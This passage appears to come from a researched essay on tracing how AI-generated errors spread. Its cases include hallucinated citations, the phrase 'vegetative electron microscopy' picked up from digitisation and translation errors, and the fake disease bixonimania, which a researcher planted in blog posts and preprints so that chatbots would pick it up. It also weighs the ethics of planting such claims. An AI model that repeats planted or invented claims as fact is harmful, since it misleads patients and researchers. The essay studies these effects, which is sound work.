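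It is unclear how much of this spread was copying, because models may have invented the title several times independently. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises an analysis of this case, which found that such references combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways. To measure how often a model would produce the reference without earlier copies prompting it, researchers can ask it to write about the topic many times. Spennemann (2026) had ChatGPT 5.3 write 100 essays under the phantom paper's title to examine the references it gave.

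Comparing models can also help trace an invented reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that requiring at least three to agree on a reference raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, so different models seldom invent the same one. If an invented reference appears in many papers, either people have copied it or a single model keeps producing it. Two papers that give the same wrong page numbers for it are more likely to have a common source than two that share only its title.

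Some of the papers citing Williamson's phantom are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay suspects that human error explains at least some of them, but notes that they come from poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong. People can spread a non-existent paper without a model. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes an invented article that the publisher Elsevier used in its guidelines to show authors how to format a reference. It had 398 citations by October 2017. Software faults can also produce suspicious references. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) excluded some after contacting researchers and learning of causes such as errors in reference-management software.

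### A nonsense phrase and an invented disease

"Vegetative electron microscopy" has no meaning, yet by April 2025 it had appeared in 22 scientific papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two separate accidents. First, software digitising journal papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

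The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from the web archive Common Crawl.

As far as is known, then, the phrase passed from people to models. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate ChatGPT, although their writers may have used translation software. Later authors could have taken the phrase from a model, copied it from an earlier paper or repeated the translation mistake. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a chemist had noticed the phrase by November 2022, in a paper from earlier that year, and that such odd phrases can be signs of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research. Because people first made the error without a chatbot, finding it in a new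 paper doesn't show that it came from one.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a supposed eye condition caused by screens, so its origin is known. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes planting the name in blog posts and preprints. The preprints' lead author has a name that translates as "the Lying Loser", the text states that the entire paper is made up, and the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Chatbots still suggested bixonimania to people who described their symptoms, but only after suggesting real conditions such as allergies.

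Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates one such answer, from Microsoft's Copilot, to 13 April 2024. That was before the preprints appeared, so Copilot had probably found the blog posts through a web search.

A peer-reviewed paper then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. According to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026), the paper appeared in the journal Cureus, which later retracted it. Its authors may have learned of the disease from a chatbot, but they could also have found the preprint themselves, so the name is a flawed tracer of chatbot influence. A better tracer would be a detail that a chatbot added and the planted texts lacked, such as a made-up figure for how many people have the disease.

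Nobody recorded which of the later authors had used a model, so neither these cases nor Williamson's phantom paper can confirm spread from a model's user to a non-user. They also provide little evidence about belief, because an author can copy a reference without reading it, let alone agreeing with it.

To study belief, researchers could ask verified non-users whether they have heard of a condition that exists only in chatbots' answers, whether they think it is real, and who told them about it. Some people claim to recognise any name they see, so the survey should include a second invented name that no chatbot has ever mentioned. If 3% recognise the condition and 2% recognise the control name, about 1% have really heard of the condition. Bixonimania is no longer suitable because news reports about the hoax have made it famous.

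Planting another made-up disease would raise ethical problems. Osmanovic Thunström consulted physicians and patients about how to limit the harm, but people who asked chatbots about sore eyes had not agreed to take part and could have received a false diagnosis. A researcher also can't take back a false claim once other papers have cited it or developers have trained models on it. Planting a harmless claim outside medicine and setting a date to remove and disclose it would reduce the risk. Researchers could instead search for mistakes that models already make, but they couldn't control where else those mistakes appear.

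### What companies would have to share

Stance profiles, like word lists, depend on access to the models people were using at the time. AI companies would need to keep retired models available to researchers, along with any hidden instructions each ran on and the dates when it was the default. They would also need to describe their training data. Snoswell and colleagues had to infer where models had picked up the nonsense phrase because OpenAI and many other developers refuse to give precise details about that data.

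To use blocks and outages, researchers would need weekly counts of users by region and broad topic. Companies could help even more by releasing a new default model a month early in randomly chosen cities. Researchers could then compare non-users in the early and late cities, and because the cities were chosen at random, shared causes would be much less likely to explain any difference. A month may be too short for beliefs to change, but it would be long enough to see whether the new model's phrases and arguments had started to appear in local conversation.

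Social media platforms would have to share which posts people saw and whether the platform's own AI tools had written or edited them. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Researchers would need individual records, rather than public totals, to link a person's exposure to their opinions. They would also need participants' consent and a secure way to handle the records.

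Even with these data, attributing a change to one company's model becomes harder as people use more of them. The score for a survey question then has to be a weighted average. Suppose the public's average answer is 50, one model's is 80 and another's is 40. If the first model has 70% of the use, the score is

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 − 50 = +18,

but if it has 30%, the score is only +2. The relevant shares are those among the people a non-user listens to, which may differ greatly from the national figures.

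Models often lean in the same direction, but to different degrees. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' data, GPT-5.6 Luna turned 14.9% of posts disputing climate change into posts that acknowledged it. The figure was 28.6% for one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 50.1% for a small model from the French company Mistral. If non-users' opinions moved in this direction, researchers might attribute the change to models as a group, but they would struggle to tell which model caused it. Natural experiments would also lose some power. If ChatGPT were blocked today, many of its users would switch to Gemini or Claude, and if those models lean the same way, the people around those users would keep hearing much the same opinions.
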